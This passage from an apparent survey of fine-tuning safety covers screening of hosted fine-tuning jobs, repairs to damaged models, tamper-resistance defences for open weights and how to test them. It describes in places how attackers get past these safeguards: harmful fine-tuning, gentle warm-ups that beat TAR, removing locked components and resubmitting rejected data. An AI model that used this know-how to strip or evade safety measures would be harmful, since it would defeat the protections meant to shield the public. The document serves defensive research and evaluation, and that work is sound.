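| 0.1% | 6 | 4 | 100 | 95% |

If one job in 100 is malicious, nearly two thirds of the customers the auditor flags are innocent. That share would rise to 89% if the false-alarm rate were actually 5% and the auditor detected 60.1% of malicious jobs.

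An auditor this accurate could be useful for choosing which jobs a person should review. In the middle row, staff would review 155 of 10,000 jobs, which is manageable. Blocking all 155 automatically would be much harder to justify. Running the audit again would be of limited help, because whatever made a harmless dataset look suspicious the first time would still be there.

The jobs an auditor misses also matter, because a customer who can revise and resubmit a rejected dataset gets several chances, and an attacker would choose the kinds of attack that the auditor catches least often. A provider should therefore count rejected jobs against the account, but cautiously, since an honest customer with an awkward dataset will also be rejected several times in a row.

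### Wrongful blocks

Customers complain in forum posts that their fine-tuning jobs were blocked over harmless data. The posts give some idea of what goes wrong, but they can't show how common the problem is, because nobody else can inspect the datasets and people whose jobs go through have no reason to post.

Some customers had a legitimate need for unpleasant data. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic training a model to classify political discourse had a file blocked, and thought crude language in the debates might be the reason. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a similar problem with Microsoft's service while building a classifier that needed violent examples. Ayala's organization already had approval to change the content filters on deployed models, but the check on training data still failed the job.

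OpenAI's public moderation tool is evidently a poor guide to whether a fine-tuning file will pass. Some customers had files rejected but couldn't find anything wrong with their data. One of them had run every example through the tool before OpenAI rejected the file, and the tool flagged hardly any. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported the same mismatch at Microsoft. Conversely, OpenAI accepted HelpSteer, a public dataset on which Egler and colleagues trained models, even though the tool flags about a tenth of its examples.

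Results can also change over time or between models. A customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* said OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for every GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same data, random seed and settings as an earlier job. The first model had passed the gate, but the second failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again, which suggests a fault on OpenAI's side.

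Chance alone can also produce such reversals. If a gate fails any model that gives more than five unsafe answers to 100 questions in a category, a model that answers unsafely 5% of the time will pass about 62% of the time. More categories make flukes more likely. If a sound model had a 1% chance of failing each of 13 categories, and the results were independent, it would fail at least one 12% of the time. A provider can reduce these chance effects by asking more questions and retesting models that narrowly fail.

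Clearer explanations would help honest customers. The error that Ayala received named the type of harm and pointed to sample lines in the file, so the organization at least knew what the check had flagged. But the same details would show an attacker what to change. An appeal to a human reviewer avoids that problem, though it takes staff time and requires someone to read the customer's data.

Screening can even interfere with safety measures. According to one reply in the thread with the job log, OpenAI's file check may reject examples that pair harmful questions with refusals, which a careful customer would add to keep the model's refusals intact.

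### Repairing the finished model

When a model fails the safety check after training, the provider could repair and retest it before rejecting the job. This would suit customers whose harmless data accidentally weakened the model's safety, since they would keep most of the fine-tuning they paid for.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, do the repair with more fine-tuning, on a single example. The example pairs the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a short refusal, and the model trains on it for ten epochs. To choose it, the researchers started with 256 harmful questions and refusals, and searched for the selection w that minimizes

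$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harm}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\theta_0} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta(w)}\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{task}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\theta^*} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta(w)}\bigr)$$

plus a small term that keeps the search stable. D measures how much two models' answers differ. The original model is θ₀, the fine-tuned one is θ*, and θ(w) is the model after repair. The first part of the formula asks the repaired model to treat harmful questions as the original did. The second asks it to do the customer's task as the fine-tuned model does. The same example then served for all the open models they tested, so a provider would not have to repeat the search for every job.

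| Model | Training data | Attack success rate before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100 harmful examples | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmless database queries | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% |

The repair took a minute or two and hardly affected the customer's task. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on database queries mixed with harmful examples, its score on the queries was 97.3 before the repair and 97.1 after. The repair also worked when the attacker had guessed the repair example and trained the model on a harmful answer to the same question.

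Surprisingly, one example is enough. The researchers attribute this to different refusals pushing the weights in much the same direction. They broke the gradient of a single refusal into separate directions and found that 20 of them held 92% of its strength in Llama-3.1-8B. These directions overlapped heavily with those from the full set of refusals. The choice of example still matters. On a damaged Llama-2-7B that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests, the best general examples brought the rate to zero, while one about malware left it at 16.4%.

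After the repair, all three open models refused more often than they had before fine-tuning, so the repair may make models refuse too readily. The main results cover task accuracy and general ability, but not how often a repaired model refuses harmless requests, so a provider should measure that before adopting the method. The provider should also repeat the repair after every later fine-tuning job, since more training could undo it.

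One-shot patching requires only ordinary customer access to a fine-tuning service. The GPT-4.1 repair used OpenAI's standard service and ten examples, the minimum OpenAI accepts. A cooperative customer could do the same on any service that allows further training of a tuned model, although OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027.

### Patching someone else's fine-tuned model

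Many companies never fine-tune a model themselves. They download and deploy one that a stranger has fine-tuned, without knowing the data or settings used. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes a patch that requires no training and can be used by these companies or any other cooperative user of open weights.

The first step uses only the original safety-trained model. The researchers give it harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal state just before it answers. In each layer, they subtract the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, and scale the difference to length 1. The result, v, is the layer's safety direction. They then compute a change to each weight matrix W that writes to the layer's output:

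$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}, \qquad \Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W)$$

The product vᵀW gives the part of the matrix's output that lies along the safety direction v, and the patch increases that part by a fraction λ. With λ = 0.2, the setting for the smaller models, that part grows by 20% and the rest of the output stays the same. The company saves the changes as a LoRA file and adds them to any model fine-tuned from the same original. Finding the directions for a model with one to two billion parameters takes a minute or two on a single older graphics processor.

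Han and Takahashi tested the patch mainly on small models that other people had published. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests, and general ability. Eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B had lost an average of 4.9 points on refusing harmful requests compared with Meta's safety-trained version. The patch raised their scores by 8.5 points, making them safer than Meta's version on that measure. Across all four measures, the models had lost 4.2 points and regained 2.3 with the patch.

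One of the eight models in those averages is Meta's base model, which had not yet had instruction or safety training, so fine-tuning had not eroded anything in it. Without it, the average loss on harmful requests falls to 3.1 points, and the loss on cyberattacks falls from 4.8 to 0.6. Another is an abliterated model, which has had its refusals removed, but it lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests. Either the abliteration barely worked or the score misses much of what such editing does.

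The four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B had a different problem. On average they were no less safe than the original, but they scored 20.1 points lower on harmless requests because they refused so many. A patch that strengthens refusals is poorly suited to this problem. It still recovered about a third of the overall loss, but with a sharper trade-off between safety and usefulness than on Llama. A company should find out what kind of damage its model has before patching it.

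In the work on one-shot patching, Zhang and colleagues repaired larger models, but they had damaged those models themselves under known conditions. Han and Takahashi tested their patch on models that other people had altered, which is closer to what a company faces. Their patch is also a single file that works for every model in a family, and the company can remove it if it causes trouble.

The attackers in this threat model are the company's own users, who can send harmful requests but cannot modify the weights. The tests used fixed lists of such requests, and Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch withstands prompts optimized to defeat it. They also warn that publishing safety directions could help people remove refusals, because abliteration relies on similar directions.

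## Protection that has to survive in released weights

Before publishing a model, a developer can shape its weights so that later harmful training works poorly, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Most research has focused on shaping the weights. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences of this kind and found that they follow four templates.

An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can succeed by preventing either. Twelve of the fifteen are anchoring defences, which try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three are self-destruction defences, which let the model learn it but try to make the model lose its general ability in the process.

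Three losses recur in the formulas. The alignment loss, A, is high when the model fails to refuse harmful requests or answers ordinary ones badly. The harmful loss, H, is high when the model is bad at producing harmful answers, so the attacker tries to lower it. The capability loss, C, is high when the model does poorly on ordinary tasks. The developer looks for weights θ that make the whole formula small, and α, β and λ set how much each term counts.

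### Refusals that withstand small changes

The first template trains the model to stay safe when something disturbs it slightly:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} A(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,C(\theta)$$

Δ is the set of disturbances the developer considers, and δ is the most damaging one. Training makes the model behave as well as possible under δ. Some methods disturb the weights, as the notation suggests, and others disturb the activations.

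Vaccine disturbs the activations. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, had noticed that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts a model's activations on its old safety examples, and that more harmful data shifts them further. Each step of their safety training therefore runs the model twice. The first run takes a batch of harmful questions with safe answers and computes, for each layer l, the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output e. The program converts these gradients into shifts:

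$$\epsilon_l = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\sqrt{\sum_k \lVert \nabla_{e_k}\mathcal{L} \rVert^2}}$$

The shifts have a combined Euclidean length of ρ. If a model had two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, and ρ were 2, the shifts would have lengths 1.2 and 1.6. The second run adds the shifts to the activations, and the program updates the weights to make the safe answers likely despite the shifts. Running the model twice roughly doubles the time per training step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds on Llama-2-7B.

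Vaccine's gains were modest. The models were fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 90% sentiment classification and 10% harmful. Afterward, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 55.2% of harmful questions, and one trained with Vaccine to 48.2%. With 20% harmful data, the figures were 60.0% and 56.6%. The models were also not very safe to begin with, since the ordinary one gave harmful answers to 48.6% of the questions even after fine-tuning on only harmless data.

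Vaccine was designed for a hosted service, but Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Representation Noising* against an attacker who controls both the training and the data. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmful examples only and scored its harmfulness from 0 to 1. With 1,000 examples and a low learning rate, the model scored 0.28 with Vaccine and 0.47 without it. With 10,000 examples, it scored 0.73 with Vaccine and 0.74 without it.

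### Removing what harmful answers depend on

A model that refuses can still contain everything it needs to answer. The second template tries to remove that information:

$$A(\theta) - \beta\,H(\theta) + \alpha\,P(\theta)$$

Training lowers the total, so subtracting the harmful loss makes training raise that loss. The purge term, P, penalizes useful structure in the model's activations on a set of harmful examples.

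In RepNoise, the method from *Representation Noising*, the purge term penalizes the difference between each layer's activations on harmful text and random noise, so training gradually makes those activations resemble noise. Another term preserves performance on harmless text.

Rosati and colleagues argue that the noise is essential, because raising the harmful loss alone can leave the information in earlier layers, where later training can recover it. Their comparison supports this. After an attack with 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate, a model trained without the noise term scored 0.70 for harmfulness, compared with 0.12 for RepNoise. Across all six attacks in the main test, harmfulness scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.13 for RepNoise and from 0.47 to 0.74 for the undefended model.

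Rosati and colleagues also require that others can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks, since that is much of the reason for releasing weights.

### Rehearsing the attack

The third template simulates an attack during safety training and penalizes the result:

$$A(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{attack}(\theta)$$

Here θ′ denotes the weights after the simulated attack, and R is high if the attacked model has a property the developer doesn't want.

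Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used this approach in TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Their main goal was to stop models from providing knowledge useful for weapons. They measured success with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on related expert topics, where random guessing scores 25%.

The developer first applies an ordinary method for suppressing the knowledge, which doesn't need to resist tampering. TAR then repeats the following steps 750 times:

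1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how confidently the attacked copy predicts text on the forbidden subject, and compute the gradient that would make it less confident.
3. Apply that gradient to the original model, together with one that preserves its behaviour on permitted subjects.

In step 3, TAR uses the gradient at the attacked weights to approximate the gradient with respect to the original weights, because the exact calculation may not be feasible. It would have to trace how each original weight affects the outcome of all 64 attack steps.

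Protection depends heavily on the choice of penalty. An older approach rewarded the model for making the attacker's loss as high as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the model learned to make this loss rise sharply in the first few attack steps, after which the attack proceeded normally. Rewarding uncertainty instead gave protection throughout the simulated attack.

On biosecurity questions, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%. The TAR version scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 attacks. Six of those attacks raised the score above 50%, and the best reached 68%, which is a serious problem because an attacker needs only one that works. TAR also lowered the model's scores on permitted subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was less effective at protecting refusals, where attacks still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for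 the ordinary model.

### Making harmful training damage the model

In the fourth template, the developer accepts that the attacker may succeed in making the model harmful and tries to make the result useless:

$$A(\theta) + K(\theta)$$

The coupling term, K, links progress on harmful examples to losses on ordinary ones. A 2026 method called SEAM does this with gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the harmful loss and g_c the gradient of the capability loss. SEAM trains the two to point in opposite directions by lowering the cosine of the angle between them. To see why this should hurt an attacker, consider one attack step of size η:

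$$C(\theta - \eta g_h) \approx C(\theta) - \eta\, g_c^{\top} g_h$$

If the gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the capability loss rises. With gradients of length 2 and 1, a cosine of −0.5 and a step size of 0.01, each step adds about 0.01 to the loss. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the harmful loss, so it includes some anchoring.

The approximation holds only for small steps near the released weights, so the gradients may not stay opposed once the model has moved further. An attacker who also trains on ordinary examples could recover some of the lost ability. Cooperative users whose data contain harmful examples they never noticed might also find that a self-destructing model gets worse at their task for no apparent reason.

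### What happened when the attacker kept training

Every template depends on something finite that the developer chose before release. Zloczower and colleagues predicted that longer training would overcome it, and tested six of the fifteen defences.

| Template | What the protection covers | Methods | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability under small changes | Disturbances up to a chosen size | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
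| Removing harmful information | Activations as they were during safety training | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA | None |
| Simulated attacks | A short rehearsed attack | TAR, MLAC, Booster, *Antibody*'s alignment stage, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA | Booster, CTRAP |
| Harmful training that damages capability | A link trained in at release | SEAM, SDD | SDD |

The researchers applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They then attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs, and attacked the undefended models in the same way. Each attack trained on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points during each attack, they measured the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new harmful prompts and accuracy on 600 general questions.

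Harmfulness was higher at the end of fine-tuning than at release in all 72 defended runs. That count alone is weak evidence because it includes rises as small as 0.022, but the average rise was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after three epochs: the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

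Of the four methods explained above, they tested only Vaccine. Its score on Llama-2 rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest rate. The attacked model's capability score also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537, so the attacker gave up no capability.

VAA on Zephyr was the exception, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any learning rate. VAA identifies the safety examples a model forgets most easily under harmful training, then concentrates on them while perturbing the weights. But the defended model started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one, and ended at 0.378 at the highest learning rate. A developer would have to damage the model considerably before release to get this protection. On Qwen3, harmfulness under the same defence rose to 0.363 before falling to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker got a partly harmful but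 much less capable model.

The attack was fairly mild in two respects. The defences were trained on separate examples from BeaverTails, the public dataset that also supplied the attack data, so their training covered the same kinds of harm. The attacker also did not try to exploit how any particular defence worked.

The evidence has several limits. The researchers ran each combination only once, with one attack dataset, and had used the same 600 questions to choose settings for four of the defences. They adapted SAM-unlearning to protect refusals, a task it may not suit because it was built to remove biological knowledge. The attacks lasted only three epochs, so VAA might fail on Zephyr under a longer one. The experiment did not include SEAM, RepNoise or TAR, though a different kind of test had already produced evidence on RepNoise and TAR.

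### Running the same attack again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original tests of RepNoise and TAR on the models their developers had released. For RepNoise, it used the original code, data and settings and changed only the order of the training examples, running each attack five times with different random shuffles. The published results fell within the range of these runs, but at the two higher learning rates the worst of the five runs made the defended model nearly as harmful as an undefended one. Attacks that used standard training software instead of the original code broke the defence more consistently.

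TAR had the same weakness. The researchers repeated three attacks that had failed or only partly succeeded in the original tests. Each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to the undefended model's score, at least once in five tries.

TAR seems to work largely by making the first few training steps so disruptive that they ruin the model, so an attack that starts more gently avoids most of the effect. This weakness is uncomfortably close to the one that Tamirisa and colleagues had found in the older approach and tried to eliminate.

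Neither TAR nor RepNoise removed the information it was supposed to remove. Qi and colleagues trained the TAR model only on biology text that the defence was meant to leave alone, and the model recovered most of its harmful knowledge. RepNoise largely lost its protection after training on 100 harmless examples, though these came from sets chosen to be especially damaging to safety. Training data without harmful knowledge cannot teach that knowledge, so the models must still have contained it.

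The protection in an early version of the TAR model failed without any fine-tuning. The model scored no better than chance on the standard WMDP test, but it got more than 45% when the researchers put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that the problem is more general. Without any fine-tuning, well-known attacks raised success rates against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

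Claims about how much fine-tuning a protection can withstand have tended to shrink under outside testing. According to Qi and colleagues, the 2024 version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the version published in 2025 claimed only hundreds. Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the literature, where inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to around several hundred steps at best.

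A training step usually covers several examples, though. At the batch size of eight in the 72-run experiment, 400 steps would cover 3,200 examples, and at a batch size of 64 they would cover 25,600. Part of the apparent gap may therefore come from comparing steps with examples. Anyone claiming resistance should report the number of steps, the batch size and the number of distinct examples.

### Leaving the knowledge out

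A developer can avoid leaving hidden knowledge in a model's weights by never training the model on it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data. An attacker who fine-tunes such a model has to teach it the subject, which should take far more data than reviving knowledge that is already there.

In their review of safeguards for open models, Casper and colleagues say that filtered models can resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, a better result than outsiders have found for any of the methods above. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. These figures come from the method's developers, and Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* work, also co-wrote the review. An outside test like the one Qi and colleagues ran would make the comparison fairer.

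Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole areas of science or engineering, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. A model can write an abusive message using words that appear everywhere, so there is no separate body of text to remove. Narrow scientific topics have also been difficult to filter. The same material teaches both attack and defence in hacking, and nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate them.

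Results also depend on how the developer filters the training data. One attempt at filtering made little difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss. The reasons are hard to check because developers rarely publish how much they removed. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. A developer may discover that the filter missed something only after a long training run, and then has to start again. A company that builds on someone else's model can't use this method.

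Filtering also fails if the user supplies the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. Many models can now search the web, so a user may not have to find the text. A model that wasn't trained on the subject may be worse at choosing what to search for, as a person would be, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Refusal training would help in a hosted model, but a user who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, and filtering was supposed to be the protection that remained after that.

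### Locking part of the model

All of these defences let the attacker change every weight. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a release in which most weights remain trainable but a small component after the last layer stays fixed. This component prevents the model from learning from harmful examples.

To build it, the developer runs harmful examples through the model and collects their final hidden states. The developer then finds directions in which these states have almost no component, and makes a fixed matrix W from them. For a new hidden state h, the component computes

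$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

which is roughly the share of h that lies in those directions. Harmful examples should have a very low ratio and harmless ones a higher one. During training, if r(h) is at or below a threshold τ, the component sets the gradient to zero, and the example has no effect on the layers before it.

The component must not change the model's answers, so it has two parts that cancel out. The first multiplies h by s = hWhᵀ, giving y = sh. The second computes yWyᵀ, which equals s³, takes the cube root to get s, and divides y by s to recover h. On all 500 harmless samples, the protected models had the same most likely next token as the originals.

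The headline results show that the protection works on harmful examples the developers already had, but they don't show whether it resists an attacker who brings new ones. After training on 100 harmful examples from JailbreakBench, an undefended Llama-3.1-8B answered 74% of harmful requests, while the protected version answered 1%, the same as before the attack. Training left the protected model's rate unchanged in all six combinations of model and dataset. The developers had set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example they held, including the attacker's. If the component blocks every example in the training set, the layers before it get no signal from the data, so the success rate should not change.

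In another of the paper's tests, on BeaverTails, a threshold that blocked all the harmful examples also blocked 21% of the safe ones for Qwen3-14B and 31% for Llama. In a separate test with training data unlike the developer's, the share of harmful examples blocked fell from 100% to zero at a high learning rate. The exact version of the method ran out of usable directions after 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset. An approximate version can use hundreds, but it blocks more safe examples as that number grows.

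The larger problem is that anyone who downloads the model can remove the component. Huang and colleagues exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain it, because they say this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That is doubtful for the version they tested. Its two parts cancel out, so a model without them should give the same answers and train normally. The block is also a rule for computing gradients, and a user who downloads the model computes them with their own software, which can ignore the rule. *Antibody*'s reweighting has the same weakness.

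Marking the weights as frozen does nothing by itself, because the user decides which weights to train. Huang and colleagues suggest several ways to enforce the lock. They also discuss merging the component with the neighbouring layer so that nobody could remove it cleanly. They describe their work on this as preliminary, and it shows only that merging may be possible. It is unknown how long the merged layer would withstand someone trying to separate it.

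They also suggest encryption, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt weights to use them. Encryption could still protect the weights if the model ran only on special secure hardware, or if the developer kept some layers on its own servers. Casper and colleagues consider both as intermediate steps before a full release. Requiring special hardware would prevent many users from running the model. Keeping layers on a server slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A third option, computing directly on encrypted data, is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the billions in Llama.

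If these arrangements work, it is because users can no longer run the whole model independently, so the developer or a hardware maker keeps some control. They are closer to hosting than to open weights, and anyone who claims that a lock protects a released model should say what enforces it. Huang and colleagues note that their assumption is easier to meet in hosted fine-tuning. The method may be more useful there, because a provider could run it on its own machines, where the customer cannot remove it.

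### What delay is worth

Defenders of this research can reply that no protection lasts forever. Qi and colleagues mention burglary ratings for safes, such as TL-15, which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Such a safe is still useful even if a burglar could open it in an hour. Rosati and colleagues similarly defined a successful defence as one that takes more resources to break than the attacker has.

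The argument is sound in principle, but the delay has to be long enough to matter. Fifteen minutes is valuable to a shop because an alarm can bring the police in that time. No one will interrupt a person attacking a downloaded model at home, and if an attempt fails, they lose only the computing time and can start again from a fresh copy. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suppose an attack costs $20 and a defence stops it four times out of five. The attacker then needs five attempts on average, which cost $100. That would put off some casual users, but the first person to succeed can upload the result for everyone else.

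It is also unclear how much the current methods delay harmful training. In most of the defended runs in the 72-run experiment, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues still conclude that defences mostly delay harmful training, and some clearly limited how far it went. But the attacks all began with a slow warm-up designed for the full three epochs, so the experiment can't show the least training an attacker would need.

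TAR delays attackers, but it also lowers the model's score on permitted subjects by 10.6 points. That loss affects everyone who downloads the model, including the great majority who would never attack it. A developer has to weigh it against the extra work for attackers, which may take no more than an evening.

A defence that only delays the loss of safety behaviour may be enough in a hosted service, where the provider can limit how long each customer trains. For example, a defence that lasts for 500 steps may suffice if each customer is limited to 300 steps across all jobs. Delay can also help cooperative users of open weights, who stop training when their task is done. Qi and colleagues count protection against this kind of accidental damage as real progress, provided that its developers don't present it as protection against attackers.

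Filtering knowledge out of a model may hinder attackers for longer than making the model resist further training. Computing gets cheaper every year, but an attacker who wants to teach a filtered model about biological weapons must still find and recognize good material, which takes some expertise. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much of an obstacle this is. A published collection of such material would weaken this protection for every model that relies on it.

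If a developer mainly wants time, for instance to see how people misuse a new model before it is widely available, a staged release is more dependable than a defence trained into the weights. The developer can first offer the model through its own service or to a limited group, and publish the weights later. Unlike a trained-in defence, this lets the developer watch what happens during the delay and change its mind about publishing.

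## Running the test that the setting calls for

The result of testing a safety-preserving method depends on what the tester, who plays the attacker, is allowed to do. In a test of a hosted service, the tester should have the same options as a customer and face the same checks. In a test of open weights, the tester should have access to every control point and face no checks. Confusing the two settings can make a provider's training recipe look useless because the tester could switch it off, or make a released model look safe because the tester ran only one fine-tuning job with default settings.

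| | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whatever gets past the upload check | Anything |
| Objective and settings | The provider's recipe, with the customer's options tried across their full range | Anything; the tester searches for the most damaging settings |
| Length of training | The limit per job, times the number of jobs allowed | A stated budget, longer than the defender's own tests |
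| Checkpoints | Those a customer can select | Any |
| Tampering without training | None | Included |
| Provider's checks | All of them, running together | None |
| Reference | The same service without the new defence | An undefended copy of the model, under the same attacks |
| Main results | Harmful jobs that yield a usable harmful model, innocent jobs blocked, and loss on the customer's task | Highest harmfulness score with capability intact, and what the defence costs in ordinary use |

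A service that lets customers download the trained weights needs both tests, because the hosted one covers only what happens before the download.

### Testing a hosted service

The tester first lists the settings the provider fixes and leaves them unchanged. If the provider always trains with LoRA at rank 16, so does the tester. The tester needs to try the customer's options at their extremes, since an attacker has no reason to keep the defaults. *Antibody* and Surgery both protected less well at ten times their usual learning rate. On Tinker, the tester also needs to write the training objective. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that this kind of fine-tuning access allows more misuse than access to a finished model.

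Allowing only one job per attack is too restrictive, since customers can build on earlier jobs and resubmit rejected data. The tester should instead set a budget for the whole attack campaign, such as 20 jobs and $2,000, and stop early if the provider would have closed the account.

Each job should go through the full pipeline, from the upload check to the deployment gate and, if possible, monitoring of the deployed model. A harmful job succeeds only if the customer ends up with access to a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. The tester should also record where each failed job stopped, to show which check blocked it.

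The share of harmful jobs that succeed can understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If 4% of jobs succeed, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a one-in-three chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since the attacker learns from rejections, so it is better to report results per campaign as well as per job. Small tests also leave a lot of doubt, because a true success rate of nearly 5% could still produce no successes in sixty harmful jobs.

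The innocent jobs should resemble what customers actually send, including awkward cases such as training a classifier to recognize abuse. For each job that finishes, the tester runs the same job without the new defence and compares performance on the customer's task. The tester should report the share of innocent jobs blocked separately, because otherwise a pipeline that rejects every difficult job could appear to have no effect on customers' results.

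Testing the whole pipeline matters because defences overlap. The numbers below are invented. They show how many of 100 harmful jobs produce a usable harmful model, where 70 jobs use openly harmful data and 30 use disguised data.

| Protection (invented figures) | Open attacks that succeed, of 70 | Disguised attacks that succeed, of 30 | Total, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing checks only | 2 | 24 | 26 |
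| Defence A only | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| Defence B only | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Existing checks and A | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| Existing checks and B | 2 | 12 | 14 |

Tested alone, defence A looks far better than B. But A mostly stops the open attacks that the existing checks already catch, so adding it prevents only two more harmful models, while adding B prevents twelve. The separate results are not enough to predict this. Multiplying the success rates (26% × 31%) suggests that eight attacks would get past the checks and A together, but in this example 24 do.

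Protections can also interfere with each other. Suppose a gate blocks any model that answers more than 5% of its test questions unsafely, and an attack would normally produce a model that answers 30% of them unsafely. A training-stage defence that cuts this rate to 4% makes the model safer, but also lets it pass the gate. If the remaining 4% includes the answers the attacker wanted, the service would be safer without the defence.

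A provider can run the tests in every row of such a table on its own service. Outside researchers can buy fine-tuning jobs, but they can't switch individual checks on and off. They can build a similar pipeline around an open model, although the result then depends on how closely their checks resemble the provider's.

### Giving the attacker every control point

Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the tester works within a stated budget. Within that budget, the tester looks for the worst result, because a real attacker can try many settings and keep the best model. The tester also runs the same search on an undefended copy to measure what the defence adds. If the defended model ends at a harmfulness score of 0.80 and the undefended one at 0.82, the defence has achieved almost nothing, however safe the model was at release.

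TamperBench, the test suite from Hossain and colleagues, follows most of this procedure. They tested 21 open models with up to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, using nine kinds of tampering:

- Two attacks train on harmless text from books, one with LoRA and one with all the weights, to represent accidental damage.
- Two train on harmful questions and answers, again with LoRA and with all the weights.
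- One trains on the same harmful material in French.
- Three "jailbreak-tuning" attacks add a fixed framing to the harmful examples, so that the model learns to comply when it sees that framing.
- The embedding attack leaves the weights alone and optimizes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

The researchers ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack. Their software used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings, varying the learning rate over a thousandfold range, the length of training from 16 to 1,024 steps, the prompt format and, where it applied, the LoRA rank. They kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score, so a model that started at 45% could fall to 40.5%.

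All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning that presents harmful requests as educational, which had the highest score on 14 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method.

The embedding attack did comparatively little harm to the models with seven or eight billion parameters, but the researchers also put less effort into tuning it. Because one run costs seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning attack, they used a single published configuration and did not search for a stronger one. The attack's low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models resist it.

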